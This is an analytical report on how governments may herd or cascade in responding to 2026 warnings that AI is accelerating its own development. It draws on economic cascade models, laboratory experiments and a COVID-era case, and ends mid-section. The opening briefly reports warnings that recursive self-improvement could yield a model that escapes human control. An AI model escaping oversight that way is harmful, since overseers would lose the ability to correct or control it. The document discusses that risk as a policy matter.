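# Information cascades and herding in national responses to AI acceleration warnings

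## How governments can come to follow one another on AI warnings

An acceleration warning is a public claim by a developer, scientist or official body that AI is, or soon will be, speeding up its own development to a dangerous degree. Governments received several in 2026. In June Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published a report on "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems would build their own successors. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) summarised the report's thesis as being that the breakthrough is perhaps two years away and could produce a model that escapes human control. In July over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, whose models are among the most capable, asked the US government to support international work on tools to "pace" automated AI development, according to the Institute for Progress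 (IFP), a Washington think tank. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

A government that hears a warning about AI acceleration has little to judge it by, because a few companies hold most of the relevant evidence and what they publish can be interpreted in more than one way. Officials can, however, see what other governments do. If Britain restricts a model, officials elsewhere may reasonably suppose that British testers found a problem. If thirty governments do nothing, officials in another may suppose that at least one of the thirty investigated the warning, though perhaps none did.

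Herding is any tendency to act as others act, whether to learn from them, to avoid blame or to conform. An information cascade is a kind of herding in which each decision-maker rationally follows earlier ones regardless of its own evidence, so later decisions reveal nothing new. A cascade doesn't require laziness or fear. In economists' formal model, careful people can make the same mistake because each gives fair weight to what the others chose.

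### What a warning claims, and why outsiders cannot easily check it

IFP breaks the July letter into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research and development, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace it is a good response. It finds empirical support for the first, though with uncertainty, and says the other two rest more on qualitative argument. Moving from the first claim to the second assumes that automation would speed up progress, but AI could do a large share of the research while progress continued at its old rate. Much of the conflicting evidence from autumn 2026 concerns this assumption.

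On 18 November OpenAI published figures on how its staff use AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports the results from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to that account, agents finished 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed over those months, so some of the gain may reflect researchers learning what to delegate.

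Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but also found that some components of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved. On 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term loosely, for AI that helps scientists to design, train and debug later systems, so the interview may be compatible with the October report. But an official who had read only the report would come away with a different view from one who had read only the article.

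The OpenAI and DeepMind reports do not strictly contradict each other either, because OpenAI counted finished tasks while DeepMind assessed the pace of the whole research process. OpenAI had warned in September, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), that overall progress would probably lag behind its task metrics, since research has many bottlenecks, including computing power.

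Some arithmetic shows how large that lag could be. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats an AI system's capability as the product of two things, the computing power spent on training it and the efficiency of the algorithms. Speeding up only the algorithms by a factor of 2.5 to 3 would double the overall pace, which implies that algorithms supply between half and two thirds of normal progress. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally (a simple Cobb-Douglas model) and computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Doubling the effective labour of every researcher would then speed up algorithms by a factor of about 1.4, and overall progress by only 1.2 to 1.3:

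overall speed-up = 1 + *s*(√2 − 1), with *s*, the algorithms' share of progress, between 1/2 and 2/3.

So a lab could double its researchers' output and see little change in its capability trend, at least at first. Cotra used the model to estimate that AI must multiply research labour at least four- to ninefold to double the overall pace, and probably about tenfold by now, because each further discovery takes more work than the last. These figures depend heavily on the assumption of equal weights, and nobody has measured the weights well.

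The most thorough outside check so far concerns Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a team from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining internal performance data, computing and staffing figures, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. METR estimated Anthropic's improvement on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the gain. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other labs' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Readers cannot fully retrace the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to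 avoid helping rival developers. The assessment adds that much of this evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations" even for those who saw it.

Public data showed less sign of a speed-up, at least up to August. According to IFP, the independent research group Epoch AI saw no recent acceleration in its benchmarking at that point. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a METR note from the same month, examined long-running records of algorithmic improvement, such as contests to train a small language model or image classifier as fast as possible, and found no appreciable change of pace. These records may lag behind work inside the labs, and they track small, well-defined problems.

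The evidence from inside Anthropic deserves more weight than the public series, because the claim is about what happens inside companies. It makes some acceleration there likely, but it does not show how large the effect is across the industry or whether it will compound, and a government's decision depends on both. More data may not settle the matter. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, points out that experts who expect an explosion and experts who expect a plateau hold different assumptions about how AI research works, so both groups can interpret the same new figures as consistent with their views. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that measurement is also getting harder as models improve.

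### Which governments have evidence of their own

A private signal is evidence that one government has and others cannot see, such as its own model tests or a confidential briefing. Very few governments have good private signals about AI acceleration.

The United States has the best access to the leading developers, most of which are American. Goldstein notes reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers inside the National Security Agency, and the Commerce Department has a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Still, IFP calls policymakers "poorly equipped to measure, understand, and forecast" these changes and wants Congress to give the centre at least $84 million a year. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models directly and has reported security incidents of its own. China can presumably question its own developers, but they appear to trail the American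 ones, so their experience is weaker evidence about the frontier. The European Union has no comparable group of frontier developers, though its large market gives it some leverage to demand documents.

Some other countries also have national AI institutes, but what these institutes can learn depends on what they can test, and CSET observes that companies often use new models internally for research before releasing them. Acceleration is also a property of a whole laboratory and how it works, so testing a single model reveals only part of it. METR needed staffing records, computing budgets and a series of unreleased models to produce even an estimate with a wide margin of error. For most governments, the private signal on an acceleration warning is their advisers' interpretation of the same public reports that everyone else has read.

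Companies could change this by publishing more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how much research AI performs, how well people oversee it and where computing power goes. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, concedes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that labs rarely share such data. Even if they did, the developers would still be choosing and reporting the numbers. Anthropic's own index, according to which Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, relies partly on ratings by Claude.

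### Why governments may act alike

Suppose ten governments restrict the internal use of AI for AI research within a month of each other. Each may have judged independently that the danger is real, or one may have made that judgement and the other nine followed it. The timing alone does not show which happened, because governments can arrive at the same policy in several ways.

Governments that act alike may not have copied one another. They may have reacted separately to a common shock, an event or piece of evidence that reaches many governments at once. METR's assessment could have been such a shock. On the day it came out, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported the finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Ministers in ten countries could have read that and asked for a plan the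 next morning.

The remaining routes are forms of policy diffusion, in which one government's policy choice influences the choices of others. The examples below are invented.

- Learning from others: a government without a testing institute restricts a model because Britain did, and infers that British testers saw something alarming.
- Emulation, which means copying a policy because others have it, without evidence that it works: a ministry adopts a licensing scheme for AI developers because every country it likes to compare itself with has one.
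- Reputational herding, or following others because being wrong alone is blamed more than being wrong together: a minister whose advisers find the warning weak signs the restriction anyway, since no inquiry will single out one signatory of ten.
- Economic competition: a government that takes the warning seriously leaves its developers alone because it expects a neighbour to win the data centres.
- Pressure from a stronger state: a country adopts its main chip supplier's rules on AI research to keep the chips coming.

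A government can follow others for several of these reasons at once. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, predicted that other jurisdictions would copy parts of the EU's AI law, and gave four reasons: those jurisdictions may expect the rules to be good, the EU may promote them in international bodies, companies that already comply make adoption cheaper, and the EU may attach the rules to trade. The forecast was about product regulation and was made before the law was final, but a government could copy for any of these reasons without having a view on whether the underlying danger is real.

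Whether acting alike wastes information depends on whether each government still uses its own evidence. When governments react to a common shock, each can still weigh the news against what it knows privately, so no information is lost. The risk is that observers count ten reactions to one METR report as ten pieces of evidence. Learning from other governments is useful at first, because a government that acts on its own test results reveals some of what they showed. It becomes wasteful once earlier decisions outweigh anything a newcomer's own evidence could show. In the resulting cascade, each newcomer follows the earlier decisions regardless of its own evidence, so the next government learns nothing from its choice.

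A government that emulates others discards its private evidence from the start, or never gathers any. With reputational herding, the evidence exists, and an adviser may have written it down, but it doesn't affect the decision, so nobody abroad can infer it from what the government does. Competition and pressure work differently. A government that leaves its developers alone for fear of losing investment may understand the danger well. Information is wasted only if other governments mistake its inaction for a sign that the danger is small. Better evidence would not change its choice, but an agreement that bound its competitors might.

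A government's actions also convey evidence poorly because they don't show the reasons behind them. Goldstein writes that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing undefined national security concerns, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. Other governments could see the order but had to guess whether it reflected alarming test results, a trade motive or a quarrel with the company.

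### Two ways to be wrong together

Many governments may limit AI development or use even though their combined evidence would not justify doing so. This error, needless restriction, can result from an action cascade, in which governments adopt restrictions because others did. The opposite error is shared inaction, in which many governments do nothing even though their combined evidence would justify acting. It can result from an inaction cascade, in which governments do nothing because others did nothing or dismissed the warning. Either cascade can also lead to the right policy, by luck or because the first governments to decide were well informed.

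Judging governments by the pooled evidence matters because hindsight can make a reasonable decision look wrong, whether the decision was to act or not. Each government has a decision threshold, the probability of danger above which acting does less harm, on average, than not acting. If the threshold is 10% and the evidence supports a probability of 20%, a restriction is sensible even though the danger will turn out not to have existed in four out of five such cases. Two governments with identical evidence may also legitimately make different choices, because one has more to lose from a slowdown.

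Lock-in means that the common policy persists after the reasons for it have weakened. The first government to lift a restriction takes the blame if something then goes wrong, so each waits for another to go first. A restriction can also prevent the activity that would have shown it to be unnecessary. The resulting harm can be hard to see. IFP lists delayed cures and lost growth as examples, and worries that a political backlash could produce crude measures such as broad bans on new data centres. But a government can repeal a law, and the harm from a needless restriction is mostly delay.

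Inaction becomes entrenched less visibly than action because governments seldom announce that they have decided to do nothing. An observer cannot tell a country that investigated and was reassured from one that never investigated, so each month of general silence looks like further reassurance. Governments may also have fewer options the longer they wait. Anthropic's June report, as Goldstein quotes it, noted that verification regimes for other technologies took decades to build and added, "We don't have that long." Waiting does little harm if the warning is false. But if it is true and progress compounds, the system that governments meant to regulate could advance beyond what their inspectors can follow while they wait for one another, and changing the policy at that point would not recover the lost time.

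## The cascade model and the experiments that tested it

Economists first modelled information cascades in two papers from 1992. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch wanted to explain why people so often behave alike and then abruptly change course, and they published their model in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. Banerjee independently reached much the same result in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, which opens with a story about restaurants.

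A hundred people choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Going by reputation, A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of them favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A happens to choose first, and goes to A. The second person infers that tip from the choice. It cancels out her own, so she goes by reputation and also chooses A. She would have chosen A whatever her tip was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was in. The same holds for everyone after that, and all hundred eat at A, although each of them reasoned soundly and their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better. Banerjee called the damage a "herd externality", because the second person, by ignoring her own tip, did the best she could for herself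 but deprived everyone behind her of a piece of evidence.

### Governments deciding in turn

The same reasoning applies to governments, with some simplifications. They decide one after another whether to act on a warning, and each sees what earlier governments decided but not the evidence behind those decisions. Each also has a private signal, either an alarm that points to danger or a calm signal that points away from it. All signals are equally reliable and independent of one another. The stakes are the same for every government, and none gains or loses from another's choice, so the model leaves out competition, pressure and blame.

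Let *c* be the cost of needless action, and *L* the loss from ignoring a real danger, over and above what acting would have cost. If a government puts the probability of danger at *P*, the expected cost of acting is (1 − *P*)*c* and the expected cost of doing nothing is *PL*. It should therefore act when

*P* / (1 − *P*) > *c* / *L*,

or in words, when the odds of danger exceed *c*/*L*. As a probability, this decision threshold is *c*/(*c* + *L*).

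In one example, a warning has a 10% chance of being true before anyone looks into it. Signals are right two times in three, whether or not the danger is real, and ignoring a real danger is nine times as harmful as acting needlessly (*L* = 9*c*). An alarm is twice as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, so each alarm doubles the odds of danger and each calm signal halves them. The prior odds are 1 to 9, which equals *c*/*L*, so a government with no evidence would be indifferent between acting and not acting. In this example, an indifferent government tosses a coin.

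The first government follows its signal. It acts after an alarm, which raises the probability of danger to 18%, and does not act after a calm signal, which lowers the probability to 5%. Other governments can therefore infer its signal from its decision. The second government makes the same decision if its signal agrees with the first's. If the signals disagree, they cancel out, the probability returns to 10%, and the second government tosses the coin.

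If both governments act, the third knows that the first had an alarm and that the second probably did too, though the second may have had a calm signal and acted on a coin flip. Two actions in a row are 2.5 times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't, which raises the probability of danger to 22%. A calm signal of the third government's own would lower that to 12%, still above the 10% threshold. The third government therefore acts whatever its evidence, the fourth learns nothing from it and faces the same choice, and an action cascade has begun. By the same logic, the probability is 4% after two decisions not to act. Even an alarm raises it only to 8%, so an inaction cascade begins.

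If the danger is real, the first government receives an alarm and acts with probability 2/3. The second then also acts with probability 5/6, which is 2/3 for receiving its own alarm plus 1/6 for receiving a calm signal and choosing to act on a coin toss. A correct cascade therefore forms after two governments with probability 2/3 × 5/6 = 5/9. An incorrect cascade, in which neither government acts, forms with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. In the remaining 2/9 of cases the two governments disagree, no cascade forms, and the third decides as if it were the first. The probabilities of correct and incorrect cascades are the same if the danger is not real. The chance that no cascade has formed after six governments is (2/9)³, or about 1%.

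Since right and wrong cascades form in the ratio 5 to 2, two sevenths of them (29%) end up wrong. For signals of any accuracy *p*, Bikhchandani and colleagues derived the general formula in 1992:

probability of a right cascade = *p*(*p* + 1) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)].

A government that ignored the others and followed its own signal would be wrong a third of the time, so watching the others helps only a little. If 21 governments pooled their signals and went with the majority, they would be wrong about 5.6% of the time. A government deciding alone expects to lose 0.6*c*, one late in the queue 0.51*c*, and one with access to all 21 signals 0.10*c*. Whatever the accuracy of the signals, people who see only actions get less than half of the improvement they could get from seeing all the signals, according to the review *Information Cascades and Social Learning* by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and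 colleagues (2021). In this example they get a seventh.

The 5.6% figure is optimistic for AI warnings because it assumes 21 independent signals, while most governments rely on the same public reports. Governments would therefore gain less from pooling their evidence, and a cascade would also waste less because they have less private evidence.

A decision counts as "wrong" here if it does not match the truth about the danger, even if it was reasonable on the evidence. False warnings outnumber true ones nine to one in the example, so 78% of the action cascades occur when there is no danger. Joining one is still the better choice at these stakes. The difference between the 29% and 5.6% error rates represents errors that governments could have avoided by pooling the evidence they already held.

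### How much depends on the stakes

Lower stakes can keep every government from acting, even if each has an alarm. If *L* is only 4*c*, the threshold rises to 20%. An alarm raises the first government's probability to only 18%, so it does nothing. It would also have done nothing without an alarm, so later governments cannot tell whether it had one, and they do nothing either. Two alarms together would raise the probability to 31%, so two governments that shared their evidence could decide to act, while two hundred that saw only each other's decisions would not.

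The reverse happens if *L* is 19*c*. The threshold is then 5%, a calm signal leaves the probability at 5.3%, and the first government acts even though its evidence is reassuring. Two calm signals would have lowered the probability to 2.7%, which would have justified not acting. In this example, the first government's decision depends on its evidence only if *L* is between 4.5 and 18 times *c*.

Even within that range, a slight change in the stakes affects which mistakes are common. At exactly 9*c*, a government whose signal conflicts with its predecessor's tosses a coin, and the errors are evenly split. At 10*c* it acts instead, so a single early alarm is enough to start an action cascade, much as one early tip filled restaurant A.

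| Loss from ignoring real danger | Decision threshold | First government | Cascade wrong if the danger is real | Cascade wrong if there is no danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4*c* | 20% | never acts | 100% | 0% |
| 8*c* | 11.1% | follows its signal | 43% | 14% |
| 9*c* | 10% | follows its signal | 29% | 29% |
| 10*c* | 9.1% | follows its signal | 14% | 43% |
| 19*c* | 5% | always acts | 0% | 100% |

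Nobody can measure *c* and *L* for an acceleration warning nearly this precisely. Uniform inaction is therefore weak evidence about the danger unless one knows roughly what the governments thought they had to lose.

### Why a little public evidence can end a cascade

A cascade appears to have more evidence behind it than it does. In the main example, even if forty governments have adopted a restriction, the evidence for it still comes only from the first two decisions. Together, those decisions change the odds by a factor of 2.5, not much more than the factor of 2 from a single alarm.

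Suppose somebody now publishes a reassuring study, no better than any single government's own evidence. The next government starts from 12% instead of 22%. A calm signal of its own would lower that to 6%, below the threshold, while an alarm would return it to 22%. Its decision depends on its own evidence again, so the cascade is over, at least for now. In their 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues showed that even a public signal slightly weaker than a private one can end a cascade. They also calculated the effect of repeated disclosures. With signals that are right 75% of the time and no public evidence, the thousandth person is in the right cascade with probability 0.81. One public release per thousand people, on average, raises this to 0.86, and ten raise it to 0.98.

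Public evidence can do harm if it arrives before anyone has decided, because governments may follow it instead of revealing what they know. If a testing institute publishes a verdict only slightly more reliable than each government's private evidence, every government defers to it from the start. They are then all wrong about 33% of the time, whereas without the institute the late deciders would have been wrong 29% of the time. The same thing happens if the best-informed government decides first and its advantage is known to be small. In this example, a leader has to be right more than 71% of the time to leave the others better off. Disclosure during a cascade doesn't have this drawback, because the decisions of the governments in it already reveal nothing about their private evidence.

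Cascades can also end because circumstances may have changed. Bikhchandani and colleagues considered a long cascade in which there is suddenly a 5% chance that the right answer has flipped. That possibility makes the next person look at their own evidence again, and the common behaviour reverses with a probability of a little over 9%, almost twice as often as the truth does. If the truth may change in every period, cascades are temporary because old decisions become outdated, according to their 2021 review. This extension suits AI better than the basic model, because whether AI is speeding up its own development can change over time. A decision made in June on evidence from the spring may be a poor guide to the situation in December.

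These findings apply to cascades among people who are trying to learn. If governments agree because they fear blame or a trading partner's reaction, new evidence does not remove their reason for agreeing, and this kind of conformity tends to grow stronger as more governments join. How readily governments change their minds in response to new evidence is therefore a clue to why they were acting alike.

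### What the model assumes away

The basic model allows two actions, two signals and no conversation. Economists have relaxed each restriction. Wrong cascades become less likely in some versions and only form more slowly in others.

Governments usually have options between a ban and doing nothing, such as asking for reports, requiring a licence, limiting some uses or capping computing power. In theory, these options should help later governments learn from earlier ones, because a finer choice reveals more of the evidence behind it. If any small change in belief shifts the action slightly, later deciders can work out each signal and no cascade forms. Lee showed in 1993 that wrong cascades arise whenever the options are discrete, but that with enough options the eventual action comes close to the right one.

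A few extra options are less reliable, as Bikhchandani and colleagues showed with numerical examples in the review. They placed the options on a scale from 0 to 1, with the truth at either end and a penalty equal to the squared distance from the truth. With two options and signals that are right 70% of the time, the first person follows the signal. If a halfway option is added, the first person takes it whatever the signal, because the expected penalty is 0.25 instead of 0.30. Everyone after that takes it too, and nobody learns anything. With five options, the typical eventual error falls from 0.5 to below 0.2. But if signals are right only 51% of the time, 49 options are no better than three. For governments, the halfway option might be a task force or a voluntary code. It is a cautious choice, but other governments learn very little from it, particularly when the underlying evidence is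 weak, as it is with acceleration.

Strong evidence can also break a cascade. In the basic model, no signal is strong enough to do this. Smith and Sørensen proved in 2000 that people eventually learn the truth if, and only if, there is no limit to how strong a signal can occasionally be. Without a limit, someone will eventually have evidence strong enough to go against the cascade, however long it has lasted, and others will infer from that choice that the evidence was strong. A government that found dangerous behaviour in its own tests of an AI model could break a cascade in this way. But learning may take a very long time, and according to the review, very slow learning can look the same from outside as no learning at all.

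The result also fails once evidence costs something. In the basic model with a fee for each signal, however small, only the first person pays it. A conflicting signal could at most leave the second person indifferent between the options, so the second person doesn't buy one, and everyone copies the first. In richer versions more people investigate before the others stop, but Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude from several models that even a small cost of investigating prevents full learning. Testing frontier models is expensive and requires scarce staff, so a finance ministry might reasonably question paying for an institute if the country is going to follow Britain anyway.

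Governments can also explain their decisions, which the people in the model cannot do. If each person could see all the earlier evidence and not just the decisions, signals would keep accumulating and late deciders would almost certainly be right. Partial explanations help much less. The review describes a version in which each person learns the private signal of the one immediately before, and wrong cascades still form and can last forever, because the extra information is like having one somewhat better signal, which enough earlier decisions can still outweigh. If asking a predecessor for the full reasoning takes even a little effort, people eventually stop asking. A government's explanation therefore helps others in proportion to the evidence it contains, including whatever the government learned from abroad. The American order of June 2026 against Anthropic cited security concerns without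 defining them, so it was hardly more informative than a bare decision.

### Waiting for someone else to go first

The model so far assigns each government a turn, but real governments choose when to act and often have good reason to let others go first.

In the main example, a government that has an alarm could act at once or wait until two others have decided on their own evidence. If neither acts, their calm signals outweigh its alarm, and it avoids a restriction it would no longer think worthwhile. Otherwise it acts as planned, only later. Waiting lowers its expected loss as long as less than one eighth of the harm from a real danger would become unavoidable in the meantime. A government that expects a danger to develop over two years could therefore justify waiting several months.

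But the two others can make the same calculation. Chamley and Gale analysed this situation for investors in 1994. In their model, as Bikhchandani and colleagues summarise it, more people receive an opportunity to invest when conditions are good, so having the opportunity is a favourable sign. Nobody knows how many others have it. If everyone with the opportunity invested immediately, their number would reveal the state of the economy, so anyone would do better to wait briefly and look. But if everyone waited, nobody would learn anything by waiting. Each person therefore invests at once only with some probability. Investment comes later than it should, and if few people happen to invest early, the others take this as bad news and investment can stop altogether, even when conditions are good.

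When the investment model is applied to governments, acting on a warning corresponds to investing, and having an alarm corresponds to having the opportunity to invest. Several governments with alarms each wait for the others, see that no one has acted, and become less worried. No one has acted partly because they are all waiting, but even if they fully account for this, they may still conclude that the warning is probably false.

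The bias towards delay depends on the model's assumptions. Chamley (2004) found that if everyone has the opportunity to invest and a direct signal about its value, the model can have several outcomes, and people do not systematically invest too little. Other models produce a rush. In Zhang (1997), people differ in how good their evidence is, and nobody else knows how good it is. Those with better evidence have less to gain from waiting, so the best-informed person moves first, after a delay, and everyone else follows immediately. An observer would see a long quiet period and then a burst of identical decisions, all based on one person's evidence. A common shock could produce the same pattern.

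Experience may not correct the mistake, even when people can see outcomes as well as decisions, because they see only the outcomes of actions that somebody has tried. Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example with two actions. One pays either 1 or −1, the other pays either 2 or −2, and the payoff of an action becomes public as soon as anyone tries it. If the early evidence favours the first action and it turns out to pay 1, people may never try the other and so never learn that it would have paid 2.

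Inaction on AI can persist in this way. A reporting duty or an inspection regime generates records of how a laboratory uses its computing power and how much of the research its models do, which bear directly on whether the warning was true. A country that imposes neither lacks these records, so after a year its officials have learned little except that nothing terrible has happened. If the danger is real, it will presumably become apparent eventually, but perhaps too late for a correction to help. A needless restriction can also go uncorrected, but some of its burdens are visible, and people usually complain about them.

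Silence can mislead for another reason. In some models, people can see who adopted something but not who considered it and declined. If they also have no idea how many others have already decided, no cascade of refusal can start, because someone who sees no adopters can't tell whether they are the first to decide or the thousandth. But someone who knows that it is late and sees few adopters will infer that many others have declined. Governments know when a warning came out, so officials may mistake general silence for a long series of refusals.

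### What people do in the laboratory

Cascades are hard to find in ordinary data because the researcher usually doesn't know what each person knew. Laboratory experiments solve this problem because the experimenter hands out the signals.

Anderson and Holt built the standard experiment in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). One urn held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and another held two *b* balls and one *a*. The experimenter chose an urn by chance and kept the choice secret. A draw therefore pointed to the right urn two times in three, as in the example above. Students took turns drawing a ball privately, putting it back and announcing which urn they thought it was. They heard all the earlier announcements but never saw the other students' draws. They earned money for correct guesses. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the order of the draws made one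 possible. Some cascades were wrong, because whole groups could name the wrong urn when the first two draws were misleading. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the experiment and added, among other variations, one that rewarded people for agreeing with the others. They too observed substantial cascades.

Ministers are in a very different position from students guessing about urns, so it helps to look at professionals too. Alevy, Haigh and List (2006), in *Information Cascades*, ran the game with 55 floor traders from the Chicago Board of Trade and 54 students at the University of Maryland, in groups of five or six. The traders played for four dollars a guess and the students for one. Of the 1,647 decisions, 78% agreed with correct probabilistic reasoning. In 441 decisions, correct reasoning meant going against one's own draw and following the others. Participants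 did so in only 245 of these (56%), and in 55 of those 245 they joined a cascade toward the wrong answer.

The traders followed the people ahead of them less often than the students did (49% of the times they should have, compared with 61%), though the difference could have been chance. They were also somewhat worse at the probability calculations, yet they earned about as much. Part of the explanation seems to be that the traders, unlike the students, were more likely to join a cascade when the people ahead of them had reasoned well in earlier rounds. In a harder version of the game, 8 of the traders' 66 cascade decisions were wrong, compared with 25 of the students' 99.

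That harder version produced a result that may be more relevant to governments than the comparison between traders and students. The experimenters added four *a* balls to each urn, so that one urn had six *a* and one *b* and the other had five *a* and two *b*. An *a* draw was then weak evidence for the first urn, while a *b* draw was much stronger evidence for the second, so one *b* could outweigh two *a* draws. Participants made the correct decision 81% of the time when counting the draws gave the right answer, but only 44% of the time when the smaller number of draws was the stronger evidence. They tended to count the draws when they should have considered how strong each one was as evidence. A government would make the same mistake if it gave equal weight to a restriction by a country with a testing institute and the silence of a country without one.

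People generally followed others too little. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined data from 13 such experiments and compared people's choices with those that would have paid best, given how the others actually behaved. People should contradict their own signal as soon as it is more likely wrong than right. On average, they did so only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, and when following others was the better choice, they usually didn't. An earlier version of the paper estimated that they earned 53% of what was possible in those situations, hardly more than they could have earned by guessing.

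That estimate was probably too harsh. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a comment on the article, pointed out that Weizsäcker had estimated the accuracy of the signals from the data, although the participants had been told the true figures. Random variation in the draws could therefore make sound decisions look like errors. Using the true figures and 30,683 decisions from a largely overlapping set of experiments, they found that people made the better choice 60% of the time, not 44%, when they should have followed others. People earned 87% of what they could have, and contradicted their own signal once it was about 61% likely to be wrong (odds of roughly 1.6 to 1). The corrected figures are the better guide, and they still show the bias, though a smaller one.

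If governments behaved like this, cascades would start later than the theory predicts and would be right more often. In the worked example, when the third government in an action cascade receives a calm signal, the odds against that signal are only 5 to 4, relative to the government's threshold. Most laboratory participants would have followed their own signal at those odds, and later governments would have learned from that choice. Favoring its own signal in this way makes a government's own decisions slightly worse but can allow later governments to make much better ones. If governments followed their own signal in every tie instead of tossing a coin, the share of wrong cascades would fall from 2/7 to 1/5. If they also kept following it until earlier choices revealed at least three more signals against it than for it, which is roughly what Weizsäcker's 2 to 1 rule implies, the share would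 fall to 1/9.

These fractions assume that governments are consistently stubborn, but people in the experiments also made plain mistakes. Mistakes make earlier decisions less informative, so it is reasonable to rely on those decisions less. Alevy and colleagues estimated that after two matching announcements and one contrary draw, the announced urn should have had a 0.67 probability of being right, but that errors reduced this to 0.59 among the students and 0.51 among the traders. The odds for traders were therefore almost even, so ignoring two colleagues at that point showed little stubbornness.

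I would not infer much about how often governments herd from how often students do. The participants knew exactly how reliable their signals were and that everyone else's were equally reliable. They also learned the right answer after every round, and the traders improved with this feedback. The rate at which they joined wrong cascades fell from 13% to 2% between the first and last three rounds. A government may face only one acceleration warning of a given kind and might not know for years whether it judged it well. It may also have to explain to a parliament why it alone was wrong, which no one in the standard game had to do. The experiments do show that cascades, including wrong ones, occur among people whose only motive is to be right, and that people give their own evidence more weight than they should under the theory.

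### When copied decisions look like independent ones

The rational governments in the model understand that most of a cascade is copying. If they see forty restrictions, they know that the last thirty-eight add no information. Real officials probably don't discount copied decisions this way, which would change the theory a good deal.

Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve herding in rich-information settings*, studied people who assume that every earlier decision reflects only the private information of whoever made it. Such people count the first few signals repeatedly, once directly and once more in each later decision those signals influenced. They can herd on the wrong action even when choices are so fine-grained that rational people would never do so. They also become completely confident, whether right or wrong, and seeing what others do can leave them worse off on average than seeing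 nothing.

In the worked example, after ten governments in a row have acted, a rational observer still puts the probability of danger at 22%, while a naive observer, who counts each action as a separate alarm and doubles the odds ten times, puts it at 99%. After ten governments have done nothing, the rational figure is 4% and the naive one about 0.01%. The rational observer would reconsider after one good public study, but the naive observer would need about ten and would probably dismiss the first as an outlier.

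This can be true even if people also follow others too little, as the experiments found. Only a handful of people had decided before any given participant, so there were few copied decisions to mistake for independent ones. Someone may give too little weight to two neighbours and too much to fifty. The traders and students who counted draws instead of weighing them made a related error, although their draws were independent. Experiments with six players can't establish how large the naive effect is over long sequences among officials with analysts to advise them.

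Much may depend on how well people judge how common copying is. In Bohren's (2016) model, which Bikhchandani and colleagues describe in the review, some people see earlier decisions and some don't, and nobody can tell which are which. Those who decide in isolation keep adding new evidence. If the others have a roughly accurate idea of how common copying is, they end up with the right answer. If they underestimate it, they can become increasingly certain of the wrong one. If they overestimate it, they never settle, because they dismiss even a long run of agreement as imitation and change their minds whenever a few people disagree.

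If governments that have settled on the same policy are rational followers, one well-founded dissent or a modest piece of public evidence should be enough to make them reconsider, however many have adopted it. If they are naive followers, each new adoption makes the policy harder to dislodge, and officials will cite the number of countries that have adopted it as a reason to believe in the danger, or the number that have not as a reason to doubt it.

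## Lockdown adoption in early 2020

For most of February 2020, governments in Europe and the Americas knew about a dangerous new virus and did little to prepare for it. In mid-March, most of them closed schools and cancelled public events within about two weeks of one another. Researchers at Oxford recorded each country's measures day by day, so political scientists could later test whether governments had followed each other. The records also cover the period before anyone acted, but they are much less informative about it.

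### February: a warning and little response

China notified the World Health Organization (WHO) of an unusual pneumonia in the last days of December 2019. On 30 January the WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern, which obliges countries to respond. An independent panel that reviewed the response found that many countries then took only minimal action, according to UN News' *Independent panel finds critical early failings in COVID-19 response* (2021). The panel's later report called February "a lost month" and concluded that governments had not understood that the declaration was the highest alert the WHO could issue, according to Cyprus Mail's *WHO seeks greater powers to prevent future pandemics* (2021). Many countries did not prepare their hospitals, and later competed for protective equipment.

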